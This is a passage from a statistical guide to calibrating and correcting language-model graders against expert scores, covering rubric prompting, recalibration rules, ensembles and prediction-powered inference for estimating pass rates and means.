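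The paper's screening rule counts a score of 3 or below as a sign of impairment, so turning a 0 into a 1 or a 5 into a 4 doesn't change the result. The paper also argues that errors at the extremes matter most clinically, but under this rule, the more important errors are those that lower a good drawing's score to 3 or below. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 19% of the drawings that people had scored 4 or 5, GPT-5.4 flagged 55%, Claude 4 Sonnet 69% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 72%. A clinic that used Gemini would send most of its healthy patients for further tests, even though the model was within one point of the human score on 82% of drawings.

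Showing GPT-5 five scored drawings for each level improved its scoring, mostly at the top of the scale. It correctly scored 52% of the drawings that deserved a 5, up from 22%, but only 41% of those that deserved a 0, up from 35%. Removing the medical terms from the prompt made the scores worse, which is evidence against the idea that the model was being cautious about a diagnosis. GPT-5's scores also erred toward the middle of the scale on 386 drawings from a Thai clinic.

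### Graders that crowd the top or exaggerate differences

Compressed scores can also gather near the top of the scale. On a 1-to-10 scale, a grader that follows *g* = 5 + 0.5 × *e* gives scores from 5.5 to 10. Its slope is 0.5, as in the earlier example, but it scores every reply too high except a perfect one, and at a threshold of 5 it would pass them all.

Li, Qin and Liu Sheng asked Gemini Pro, in versions 1.0 and 1.5, to score 246 articles from leading information systems journals on a scale of 1 to 10. The average was 8.3, the standard deviation was 0.50, and no article scored below 6.0. The researchers interpret the narrow range as a sign that the model distinguishes poorly between papers. But all the articles had passed peer review at selective journals, so they may all have been of similarly high quality. Nobody had scored the same articles on the same scale, so neither the ratio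 nor the slope can be calculated. A narrow range of scores is evidence of compression only if experts spread their scores more widely on the same outputs.

A grader can also rate differences as larger than people do, as on the long narrative essays. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) provides another example. A decompiler turns a finished program back into code, but the result is hard to read. A language model rewrote decompiled code with descriptive names and comments, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the raw and rewritten versions from 1 to 5. One person who did not know the hypotheses scored 20 of the same pairs.

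| | Person: raw | Person: rewritten | Person's gap | Grader: raw | Grader: rewritten | Grader's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 2.05 | 4.60 | 2.55 | 1.10 | 4.65 | 3.55 |
| Structure | 3.65 | 4.25 | 0.60 | 3.15 | 4.50 | 1.35 |
| Comments | 1.45 | 4.90 | 3.45 | 1.00 | 4.85 | 3.85 |
| Overall usefulness | 3.00 | 4.25 | 1.25 | 1.30 | 4.75 | 3.45 |

On overall usefulness, the grader's gap between the rewritten and raw code was 2.8 times as large as the person's. Their scores still had a rank correlation of 0.77, and both scored the rewritten code higher in nearly every pair. They disagreed mostly about the raw code, which the person rated moderately useful and the grader rated nearly useless. Their scores for names and comments were much closer, so the person may have given these less weight when judging overall usefulness.

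The human scores, rather than the grader's, may be the compressed ones, because the person had no experience of reverse engineering and may have overestimated how useful the raw code would be to a specialist. The person was also inconsistent. When four of the pairs were repeated, the person gave the same score only 25% of the time. Random inconsistency mostly cancels in an average over 20 pairs, and the grader's gap was larger in 17 of them, so the difference between the two raters is probably real. Determining which rater is more accurate would take scores from several experienced reverse engineers.

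## Improving the grader and recalibrating its scores

The measurements described so far can reveal several faults, each of which needs a different fix. Subtracting a constant corrects a grader that is too lenient, but it does not spread out compressed scores. Averaging repeated scores reduces noise, but a grader that misinterprets a criterion will probably do so on every run.

| Fault | Sign of it in the adjusting part | Repair |
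|---|---|---|
| Constant offset | The bias is about the same at every expert level | Add or subtract a constant |
| Compression | The slope is well below 1, even after allowing for errors in the expert scores | Stretch the scores or learn new boundaries between levels |
| Noise | The same reply gets different scores on different runs | Average several scores |
| Misread criterion | Errors gather on one kind of reply, and the experts' reasons point to the same criterion | Change the rubric, the examples or the model |

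Developers should fix the grader's prompt before recalibrating its scores, because a conversion rule learned from the old prompt's scores may not fit the new ones.

### Rewriting the rubric

In a study by RAND, an American research organisation, Dev and colleagues compared five ways of prompting a grader. They tested them with five language models on four sets of responses that experts had scored: school essays (PERSUADE), answers to specialised biology questions (BioTAQ), logs of AI agents ordering DNA through a supplier's software (TwistDNA), and chatbots' responses to harmful requests (HarmBench).

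The simplest method, the single rubric, gives the grader the experts' own rubric in one prompt, and the grader returns a score. In metaprompting, a language model first rewrites the rubric with more detailed rules. Two other methods split the task. In one, the grader checks each required item in a separate call. In the other, it scores weighted subcriteria that a language model has derived from the rubric. The fifth method uses DSPy, a program that searches for prompt wording and examples to reduce the grader's error on a validation set.

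The table gives the normalised MAE for GPT-4.1, the model that did best overall with a single rubric.

| Benchmark | Single rubric | Metaprompting | Splitting the task | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 13.4% | 13.1% | 13.6% | 20.2% |
| BioTAQ | 12.0% | 12.9% | 14.4% | 12.2% |
| TwistDNA | 3.8% | 13.3% | 8.6% | 18.8% |
| HarmBench | 9.8% | 43.6% | 23.5% | 46.9% |

The study's headline result, that the single rubric cut normalised MAE by 9 to 25 percentage points, measures the benefit of a stronger model. It compares the five models with weaker ones that also used a single rubric, GPT-4.1 nano on TwistDNA and an older open model called Prometheus on HarmBench. The table is a better guide to the methods. The single rubric still does better there, though most of the differences on PERSUADE and BioTAQ are too small to matter.

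Some of the complex prompts seem to have failed outright. On HarmBench, four of the five models had an error of 43.6% or 43.7% with the rewritten rubric, and on TwistDNA four had an error of 18.8% with the DSPy prompt. Different models rarely have the same error by chance, so the prompts may have led them to give nearly every case the same score. A developer who reads a few dozen graded cases after each prompt change would notice this quickly.

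DSPy's training data was also poor. GPT-4.1 wrote responses meant to earn a particular score, a second model scored them, and the researchers kept only those that received the intended score. This filter probably removed many borderline responses. Dev and colleagues suspect that the resulting prompts overfitted to the synthetic data. The study therefore doesn't show that automatic optimisation would fail with a few hundred real outputs and expert scores.

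The rule that simpler is better had one exception. On BioTAQ, where a question can have up to 22 required items, the three smaller models all did better when they checked one item at a time. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%. None of the five models is current, and a stronger grader may benefit less from this.

A short, specific addition to the prompt can also help. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had graders score four responses to each question and counted how often the best response got the highest score. Adding one sentence about what mattered for the type of question being graded raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7%. The largest gain, 12 percentage points, was in mathematics, where the researchers told the grader to check the reasoning and the final answer. The researchers work for a company in the evaluation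 business. They wrote the sentences before collecting any data, so they did not fit them to the results.

### Scored examples in the prompt

The evidence is mixed on whether scored examples help a grader that misuses the middle of the scale. In studies described earlier, graders given five marked scripts produced essay marks much closer to human marks but still ranked the essays no better than chance, and GPT-4o became worse at grading mid-level physics answers when given a single full-mark answer.

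In *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, Thelwall and Mohammadi (2025) had language models rate 2,780 health and life science papers from one to four stars. In some runs, the prompt included four scored papers, one from each level, including the two middle levels. The researchers found only weak evidence that these examples helped, whereas averaging repeated scores helped throughout.

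The test could easily have missed a real benefit from the examples. Scores for individual papers no longer existed, so one standard was the average score of the department that submitted the paper. The other was the first author's own rating, and he is not an expert in any of the six fields. The study also measured rank correlation, which can't show whether the examples moved scores closer to the right level.

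Lail and Markham tried showing the grader one good example, one bad example or both, but none from the middle. This raised accuracy by one or two percentage points with a single call per response, but averaging eight calls removed the advantage. An example from a different category worked as well as a good one from the same category, so the benefit probably came from showing the grader how to use the scale in general.

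Developers also have to decide whether to put a scored case in the prompt or use it for recalibration. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried both in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, and examples in the prompt did poorly compared with recalibration.

None of these studies compared the same prompt with and without its middle-scoring examples. For a threshold of 4, the natural examples to try are a strong 3 and a weak 4, each with the experts' reason for the score. The developer should then compare the grader's error at every expert score, because examples that help near the threshold may cause mistakes at other scores.

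### Fractional scores from the model's probabilities

A grader that reports a 4 may have been close to reporting a 3. Before it writes a score, a language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word, here a digit). The expected score uses all of these probabilities:

*S* = Σ *k* × *p*(*k*),

where *p*(*k*) is the probability of score *k*, rescaled so that the probabilities of the permitted scores add up to 1. For example:

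| | *p*(3) | *p*(4) | *p*(5) | Most likely score | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.70 |
| Reply 2 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 4 | 4.35 |

Whole-number scores hide the difference between these replies, which is large for two cases so close to the threshold.

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, tested whether the extra detail is useful. With whole-number scores from 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B gave both responses the same score in about 42% of pairs in which GPT-4 had preferred one. With expected scores, the later Llama 3.3 70B picked the preferred response in 80% of pairs across ten benchmarks, compared with 76% for whole-number scores from 1 to 10 with ties broken at random.

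However, expected scores did not bring the graders closer to people's ratings. On the two datasets with human ratings, three of the strongest graders had an average correlation of about 0.48 with those ratings, whichever kind of score they used. Expected scores lowered Qwen3 14B's average correlation with reference ratings from 0.53 to 0.29, so developers should test them before relying on them.

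Models that reason before scoring need a different method. Once a model has written its reasoning, its score probabilities reflect only that reasoning, and another run might have reached a different score. Maia Polo and colleagues therefore sampled 50 complete answers per case and used the share of answers with each score as its probability. Fewer runs are enough if only the expected score matters. For example, if scores for the same reply have a standard deviation of 0.6 between runs, the average of nine runs has a standard error of 0.2.

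Small models may also be biased toward particular numbers. *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fujinuma, 2025) compared models' ratings of summaries on the same five-point scale numbered in four different ways. Llama 3.1 8B's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.43 with human ratings when the scale ran from 3 to 7, but only 0.26 when it ran from 2 to 6, where the model gave far too many 4s.

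Fujinuma's remedy uses a smaller model from the same family, which tends to prefer the same numbers. It replaces the log-probability of each score with

log *p*(main model) − λ log *p*(smaller model),

where λ controls the size of the correction. For Qwen2.5 14B, this raised the average correlation over the four ranges from 0.39 to 0.44. Nearly all of the gain came from the two unusual ranges, 2 to 6 and 3 to 7. On the ordinary 1-to-5 scale the correlation hardly changed, so it is easier to use that scale.

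### Reading a grader's internal activations

A model's activations, the numbers it computes while it reads a case, can contain information missing from its score. Haldar and colleagues trained probes, simple statistical models that predict the expert rating from a grader's activations. In seven of eight combinations of grader and criterion, the probe agreed with the experts more closely than the grader's own score did. The largest gains were on fluency, where Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, rose from −0.42 to 0.56 for Gemma 3 and from −0.11 to 0.60 for Qwen 3.5.

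The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they had learned from 1,280 expert ratings, while the graders had seen none. Fitting a similar model to the graders' scores closed only part of the gap. Haldar and colleagues recommend probes for diagnosis, not as a replacement for the score. If a probe predicts the experts' ratings well and the score does not, a better prompt or recalibration may recover some of the missing information. If the probe also predicts them poorly, trying another model is probably a better use of time. The method needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial graders.

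### Averaging several graders

Averaging repeated scores from one model reduces noise but leaves the model's consistent errors in place. Averaging scores from different models may also cancel some of those errors. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compared the two approaches with 16 models and 2,904 sessions in which AI agents wrote code. The researchers had used a language model to insert failures, such as exposed passwords, into real sessions, and the graders scored each failure's severity from 1 to 10.

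The reference scores came from a series of language models, not people, and these models were given the inserted failure. The researchers adjusted this process until it matched their judgment in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed. The results still mainly measure how closely the graders' scores match those of other models.

Averaging scores from different models consistently reduced error more than running one model repeatedly. For most models, repetition hardly reduced the mean absolute error (MAE). The best single model had an MAE of 0.90, the best pair 0.85 and the best three 0.82. The researchers chose these combinations using the same data on which they reported the errors, so the gain would probably be smaller on new cases.

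How much averaging helps depends on how closely the models' errors are correlated. If *m* models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)/*m*

times that of one model. Apollo found correlations of up to 0.78 between the errors of two Claude models. At that level, averaging two models reduces the typical error by only 6%. With a correlation of 0.3, the reduction would be 19%. The best combinations in the study all mixed models from different companies.

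Averaging several models' scores may help less when the grader is compared with human labels. In the essay study by Rangel and Davalos, combining models did not beat the best single model, because all the models squeezed their scores into too narrow a range. Averages may also match Apollo's reference scores particularly well because several models produced those scores.

Repeated scoring can still be worthwhile for ranking replies. In Lail and Markham's test, averaging eight scores from GPT-5.4 raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%. Ties counted as mistakes, and the share of questions with a tie fell from 20.4% to 4.5%, so much of the gain probably came from breaking ties.

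### Offset and linear recalibration

Recalibration converts the grader's scores with a rule learned from the expert-labeled examples set aside for adjustment. The simplest rule subtracts the average grader score from the average expert score and adds the difference to every grader score.

A linear rule also stretches the scores. With *ḡ* and *ē* for the two averages, *s*_g and *s*ₑ for the standard deviations and *r* for the Pearson correlation, there are two common versions:

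regression: corrected score = *ē* + *r* × (*s*ₑ/*s*_g) × (*g* − *ḡ*)

spread matching: corrected score = *ē* + (*s*ₑ/*s*_g) × (*g* − *ḡ*)

Suppose a grader on the 1-to-6 support scale has an average of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 0.6. The experts have an average of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.2, and the correlation is 0.7. The rules then give these results, before any score outside the scale is capped:

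| Rule | A 2 becomes | A 3 becomes | A 4 becomes | A 5 becomes | Standard deviation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 2.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Regression | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 5.8 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Spread matching | 0.8 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 1.20 | 0.93 |

Regression has the smallest typical error (root mean square), but its scores are still less spread out than the experts' because it is designed to keep uncertain predictions near the average. Spread matching restores the full range but makes larger errors on individual replies. Regression is better for a company that reads individual scores, while spread matching is more useful for showing how many replies are very good or very bad.

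Errors in the expert scores make the regression line less precise but don't change its slope on average, because the expert score is the quantity the line predicts. The same errors widen the spread of the expert scores, so spread matching stretches the grader's scores too far. If each case has one expert score with a reliability of 0.57, the stretch is about 32% too large.

None of the three rules changes a pass/fail decision in this example, because a 3 still fails and a 4 still passes at a threshold of 4. A company whose grader makes mistakes at the threshold may therefore see its MAE improve while it keeps blocking the same replies.

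If the developer drew extra intermediate replies, these formulas need the sampling weights too.

### Monotone recalibration

A monotone rule can have any shape, as long as a higher grader score never gets a lower corrected score. The usual method, isotonic regression, starts with the average expert score at each grader score and merges neighbouring averages that are in the wrong order.

| Grader score | Cases | Average expert score | Corrected score |
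|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 30 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 40 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 20 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Here the experts gave slightly lower scores on average to the grader's 4s than to its 3s. The method merges the two groups and gives them their joint average, (30 × 3.4 + 40 × 3.2)/70 ≈ 3.3. The corrected scores have exactly the same overall average as the experts' scores, but they no longer separate 3s from 4s. More labels would restore the distinction if the wrong order was due to chance, but if the order stays wrong, the grader can't distinguish these replies and needs a better prompt.

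*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression to recalibrate three graders of medical diagnoses, with 330 evaluations by expert panels. The graders had been too strict. Recalibration removed the average difference between their scores and the panels', and brought the graders closer to one another. It also compressed their scores, because it raised the lower ones while the maximum stayed at 5. Isotonic regression always makes the average difference zero on the cases used to fit it, so this result doesn't show how well the recalibration works on new cases.

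Quantile matching, another monotone rule, replaces each grader score with the expert score at the same percentile. If 30% of the grader's scores are 3 or lower and 30% of the experts' scores are 2 or lower, the grader's 3 becomes a 2. *Quantiles, Not Points* tested a version of this rule against other methods on five datasets with human ratings from 1 to 5, with 30% of the cases held out for the final measurement. Of the 17 methods, 14 did significantly better than the raw scores. Recalibration also narrowed the gap between small and large graders. It did not improve the ranking of the replies, and the median rank correlation with the human ratings stayed at 0.49.

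Quantile matching came first overall, but one of the paper's measures was the distance between the grader's and the experts' score distributions, which this rule is designed to minimise. A grader that shuffled the experts' scores among the replies would get a perfect result on that measure. It is still useful alongside MAE, which can be low when a rule has pulled every score towards the average. A company that acts on individual replies should also check the errors at each level.

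### Cut-points and the essay study

A cut-point rule divides a continuous score into levels at learned thresholds. Rangel and Davalos tested it on the 1,000 student essays described earlier. They fitted the rule to a random set of human-scored essays and measured agreement on the rest, repeating this with 40 random splits for each set size.

Their most successful rule first combined the average score from the three best models, *m*, with the essay's length in words, *w*. In one split with 100 human-scored essays, regression gave

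*s* = −6.91 + 0.57*m* + 1.39 ln *w*.

They then placed five cut-points so that each of the six levels contained the same share of essays as in the human scores. Finally, they moved the cut-points one at a time to get the highest QWK. In this split, the final cut-points were 1.83, 2.52, 3.43, 4.08 and 5.03. One essay of 610 words got a 3 from every model, which made its *s* about 3.7. That is between the third and fourth cut-points, so the essay's final score was 4, compared with a human score of 5.

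The table shows the average results with 100 human-scored essays. A large error is one of two points or more.

| Scores used | QWK | Essays scored 5 or 6 by people that also got a 5 or 6 | Large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, uncorrected | 0.575 | 9% | 6.6% |
| Best model with cut-points | 0.538 | 53% | 19.6% |
| Three models with cut-points | 0.621 | 49% | 10.2% |
| Length alone with cut-points | 0.688 | 58% | 6.1% |
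| Three models and length with cut-points | 0.758 | 71% | 3.2% |

Applying cut-points to the best single model's scores helped identify strong essays, but it tripled the number of large errors and lowered QWK. The difficulty arose because the models gave whole-number scores, nearly all of them 2, 3 or 4, so a cut-point could only move all essays with the same score together. If a model gives a 4 to both strong and average essays, a cut-point can change all of those 4s to 5s or none of them. Even with 400 human-scored essays, QWK reached only 0.601.

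Averaging the scores of three models allows more precise boundaries, because the average can take seven values from 2 to 4 instead of three. Expected scores would allow still more values, though Rangel and Davalos did not test them.

Maia Polo and colleagues did use finer information, and their version of the method worked with single graders. It turns the grader's probabilities for the possible scores into a position on a hidden scale of quality, then learns from human labels where the cut-points lie, which gives a probability for each human score. If the cut-point for passing is 0.5, a reply at 0.9 has a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.4), or about 60%, of passing. A company could send such a reply to a person instead of deciding automatically. With 20 to 320 human labels, the method predicted human judgments better than the raw scores did, on average across six graders.

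### Why length is a doubtful feature

The combined rule's QWK of 0.758 is slightly higher than the 0.745 reported for agreement between human raters. Much of its agreement with human scores comes from essay length. In the formula above, doubling an essay's length adds 0.96 to *s*, while an extra point from each of the three models adds only 0.57 in total. If every model gave an essay a 3, the rule would give it a 3 at 300 words and a 5 at 1,000 words.

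Length predicts the human scores well, but the raters may have rewarded it for its own sake. If a grader uses length, students who know this can pad their essays, and an AI assistant trained on the grader's scores would learn to write longer replies. Rangel and Davalos advise against using length as a scoring feature for consequential decisions. They recommend reporting how well length alone predicts the human scores, so that readers can see what the grader adds.

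The relationship also varies by task. When the researchers learned the combined rule from six essay topics and applied it to a seventh, the average QWK was 0.74. On one topic with unusually long essays, the rule did worse than the best uncorrected model.

A correction can legitimately use reply length when the grader treats length differently from the experts. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) includes length in a monotone correction because graders often favour long replies. But Maia Polo and colleagues found that, on both of their datasets, all six graders gave longer replies lower scores than people did. A developer should therefore estimate the effect of length from the experts' scores for the task in question.

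### Choosing a rule without using the held-out part

More flexible correction rules need more labels. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared a linear rule with a neural network that can reshape the whole distribution of scores. With 100 human-scored cases, the linear rule matched the distribution of the experts' scores better, and the two methods had similar errors on individual cases. With 1,500 cases, the neural network did better on every measure. A developer with a few hundred labels should start with a constant offset or a linear rule and try something more flexible only if the remaining errors follow a clear pattern.

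The developer should use the adjusting part to choose the number of models and the recalibration rule, as with changes to the prompt. Choosing between versions on the held-out part makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose ten prompts each agree with the experts 80% of the time, and the developer tests each on 100 cases. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best of the ten will on average appear to agree about 86% of the time. The inflation is smaller, but still present, when the prompts tend to fail on the same cases.

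## Estimating true results from grader scores and a human sample

Even after recalibration, a grader will give some replies the wrong score. A company can still correct a system's pass rate or average score if it knows how many mistakes the grader makes, even if it doesn't know which replies they affect. For example, if a grader passes 30% of bad replies, the company can estimate how many bad replies passed and subtract them.

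### Correcting a pass rate

Take a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and suppose experts would pass 500 of an assistant's 1,000 replies. The grader passes 90% of these, or 450, and wrongly passes 30% of the other 500, or 150. Its pass rate is therefore 60% when the true rate is 50%. In general,

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

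The developer knows the observed rate and can estimate the sensitivity and specificity from labelled cases, which leaves one unknown. Solving for it gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, this is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.30/0.60, or 50%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this formula to graders. It comes from a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the same grader, the two rates compare as follows:

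| True pass rate | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's pass rate | 30% | 45% | 60% | 75% | 84% | 90% |

The raw rate is right only when the true rate is 75%, because the grader's errors then cancel out. Out of 1,000 replies, it fails 75 good ones and passes 75 bad ones. The raw rate is too high when the true rate is below 75% and too low when it is above. It also shrinks every difference between true rates to 60% of its size, so an assistant that improves from 50% to 90% seems to go from 60% to 84%.

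### The uncertainty of a corrected pass rate

A confidence interval for the corrected rate has to cover two sources of error. The graded replies are only a sample of what the assistant produces, and the sensitivity and specificity are estimates from a limited number of labelled cases. Lee and colleagues combine the two:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + θ² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁]/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)².

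Here *p* is the grader's pass rate on *n* replies and θ is the corrected rate. The sensitivity *q*₁ is estimated from *m*₁ labelled replies that the experts passed, and the specificity *q*₀ from *m*₀ that they failed. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance in each direction. The researchers also add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary incorrect verdict to each labelled group, so that the interval isn't too narrow when the grader happens to make no mistakes on a small sample.

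With 1,000 graded replies and 100 labelled replies of each kind, the interval in the example runs from about 40% to 60%. If we didn't correct for the grader's errors, it would run from 57% to 63% and exclude the true rate. Grading more replies would hardly narrow the corrected interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels. Even with unlimited graded replies, it would extend 9 percentage points either way.

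Lee and colleagues simulated this grader with these sample sizes 10,000 times at each of 21 true pass rates. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every rate, while the uncorrected ones almost never did except at a few rates. They also suggest that about 200 labels can give an interval less than 10 points wide, but their example is unusually favourable because its observed rate of 30% corresponds to a true rate of 0%, so the half of the interval below zero is cut off. At a true rate of 50%, an interval 10 points wide requires about 640 labels.

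Choosing the labels well can narrow the interval somewhat. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten replies that experts passed and ten that they failed, and use it to estimate the grader's two error rates. They then divide the remaining labels so that

*m*₀/*m*₁ ≈ (1/*p* − 1) × √((1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁)).

If the grader in the example passes 80% of replies, the ratio is 0.25 × √3 = 0.43, which for 200 labels means about 60 replies that experts fail and 140 that they pass. With unlimited graded replies, the interval is then ±7.6 points, compared with ±8.5 for an equal split. Nobody knows which group a reply belongs to until an expert has scored it, but the developer can find more failures by sampling more of the replies that the grader failed. The developer then has to use the sampling weights when calculating sensitivity and specificity.

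The company could also estimate the pass rate from its 200 labels alone. If the labelled replies are a random sample of the assistant's replies, the experts' pass rate has an interval of 7 points either way, which is narrower than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues calculated that, for a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity, the correction does better only if both are above about 0.85. Even at 0.9, it helps only if the true rate is between 17% and 83%. In a conference poster on the same work, they report that none of the graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers, was accurate enough. The correction is therefore most useful when the labels come from other replies, such as last month's, because those labels cannot give the current pass rate directly.

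### Correcting an average score

For graded scores, the usual correction needs a random sample of the replies whose average the company wants to know:

estimated mean = grader's mean over all cases + average of (expert score − grader score) over the labelled sample.

Suppose a grader gives 2,000 replies an average score of 3.4. Experts score a random 100 of them and average 3.9, while the grader averages 3.6 on the same 100. The experts average 0.3 points higher than the grader, so we estimate that they would average 3.4 + 0.3 = 3.7 on all 2,000. The experts' 3.9 alone is probably too high an estimate, because the grader also scored the sample above its overall average, which suggests that the sample's replies were better than usual.

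Statisticians call this the difference estimator, and in machine learning it is the basis of prediction-powered inference (PPI). The estimator makes no assumption about the kind of errors the grader makes, because the labelled sample measures their average effect. The grader's scores can be too severe, compressed or both. The estimator also works for pass rates, with a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0.

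How much the grader helps depends on the spread of the differences. With *N* graded cases and *n* labelled ones, the variance of the estimate is roughly

*s*²(grader scores)/*N* + *s*²(expert − grader)/*n*,

compared with *s*²(expert scores)/*n* for the experts alone. The compressed grader used earlier to illustrate linear recalibration had a standard deviation of 0.6, against the experts' 1.2, and a correlation of 0.7 with them. The differences then have a standard deviation of 0.89. With 100 labels and 2,000 graded replies, the 95% interval extends 0.18 points either way, compared with 0.24 for the experts alone.

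A poor grader can make the estimate worse. If its scores are as spread out as the experts', it only helps when the correlation is above 0.5. A refined version, PPI++, deals with this by giving the grader a weight λ:

estimated mean = experts' mean on the sample + λ × (grader's mean over all cases − grader's mean on the sample).

A weight of 1 gives the difference estimator, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. When there are many graded cases, the best weight is close to the slope of the line that predicts expert scores from grader scores, so a grader whose scores poorly predict the experts' scores gets little weight. But the developer has to estimate that slope from the same few labels. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels. Its rule of thumb is that a grader is worth using if its squared correlation with human scores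 is at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and too poor to use if it is below 0.2 (a correlation of about 0.45).

Expert scores don't always rise in a straight line with grader scores. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore replace each grader score with the average expert score for cases at that level, much like recalibrating single scores. They average these values over all cases, then add the average amount by which expert scores exceed them on the labelled cases. In simulations where the relationship was curved, this gave narrower intervals than PPI++, and both methods remained reliable. For pass/fail labels, the two methods are equally precise in large samples.

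The same paper tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders. Only 10% of the votes, between 41 and 49 per pair of models, served as labels. The average width of the 90% intervals for Claude's win rate, on a scale from 0 to 1, was:

| Method | Width of the interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 |
| Difference estimator | 0.35–0.44 |
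| Sensitivity-specificity formula | 0.76–0.96 |

The sensitivity-specificity formula was almost useless here. Even with PPI++, the graders did not narrow the interval, which would have been about 0.25 wide from the labelled votes alone. Their squared correlations with the votes were only about 0.02 to 0.2, too low to be useful by Arawjo's rule.

Whatever the method, the labelled cases should come from the held-out part, or the correction will probably be too small.

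### Samples with extra borderline cases

If the developer has labelled extra cases from some strata, the difference estimator needs weights too:

estimated mean = Σ *W*ₕ × (grader's mean in stratum *h* + average difference on its labelled cases),

where *W*ₕ is the stratum's share of all cases. Here is an example with 120 labels:

| Grader's score | Share of all replies | Grader's mean | Labels | Average of expert − grader |
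|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 20% | 1.8 | 30 | +0.1 |
| 3–4 | 30% | 3.5 | 60 | −0.5 |
| 5–6 | 50% | 5.3 | 30 | −0.1 |

The grader's overall mean is 4.06. The weighted correction is 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.18, so the estimate is 3.88. Averaging the 120 differences without weights would give −0.25, because half the labels come from the middle stratum.

Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, developed a version of PPI++ with a separate λ for each stratum. They also showed that the best way to divide the labels is in proportion to each stratum's share of all cases multiplied by the standard deviation of expert − λ × grader within it. If λ is 1 and the standard deviations in the table are 0.5, 1.2 and 0.6, the 120 labels would divide into about 16, 57 and 47. The resulting interval extends 0.14 points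 either way, hardly better than the 0.15 from labelling each stratum in proportion to its size. Extra labels in the middle therefore mainly help measure the grader's errors there, and do less to improve the estimate of the overall average.

On Seahorse, a collection of summaries with human ratings, Fisch and colleagues' method made 300 human ratings about as informative as 600 without a grader. Much of such a gain may come from dividing the cases into strata rather than from correcting the grader's scores. If every case in a stratum has the same grader score, that score cancels out of the formula, and the estimate is a weighted average of the experts' scores.

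In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how much the correction improves on this simple average. They used three sets of human preferences and the answers of 19 question-answering systems. With ten strata based on the grader's scores, correction reduced the mean squared error by only a further 1% to 5% in the main tests. They recommend starting by allocating labels in proportion to stratum size and taking a weighted average of the human labels. Giving fewer labels instead to strata where the grader was confident sometimes increased the error, because people's judgments varied there too. On the question-answering systems, using pilot labels to plan the rest of the sample and then pooling all the labels produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

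If each case has its own chance of selection, the developer can use the doubly robust estimator, which *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* recommends. For a mean, it is

estimated mean = (1/*N*) × Σ [*f*ᵢ + (δᵢ/πᵢ) × (*e*ᵢ − *f*ᵢ)],

where *f*ᵢ is the expert score predicted from the grader's score, *e*ᵢ is the actual expert score, πᵢ is the chance that the case goes to an expert, and δᵢ is 1 if it did and 0 if not. A borderline reply with a one-in-four chance of selection counts four times in the correction, and a clear one with a one-in-twenty chance counts twenty times.

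"Doubly robust" means that the estimate is right on average if either the predictions or the selection chances are right. Here the developer sets the selection chances, so a bad grader can make the estimate less precise but cannot bias it. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) extends the approach to labelled samples that differ from the cases of interest. The developer must then also estimate the weights, and the estimate can be biased if both the weights and the predictions are wrong.

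### How many human reviews are needed

The variance formula in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* also shows how many labels a grader can save. Let *n*\* be the number of expert scores that the developer would need without a grader, *N* the number of graded cases and ρ the correlation between the experts' scores and the scores predicted from the grader. If every case has the same chance of selection, the number of expert scores needed is

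*n* = *N* × *n*\* × (1 − ρ²)/(*N* − *n*\* × ρ²).

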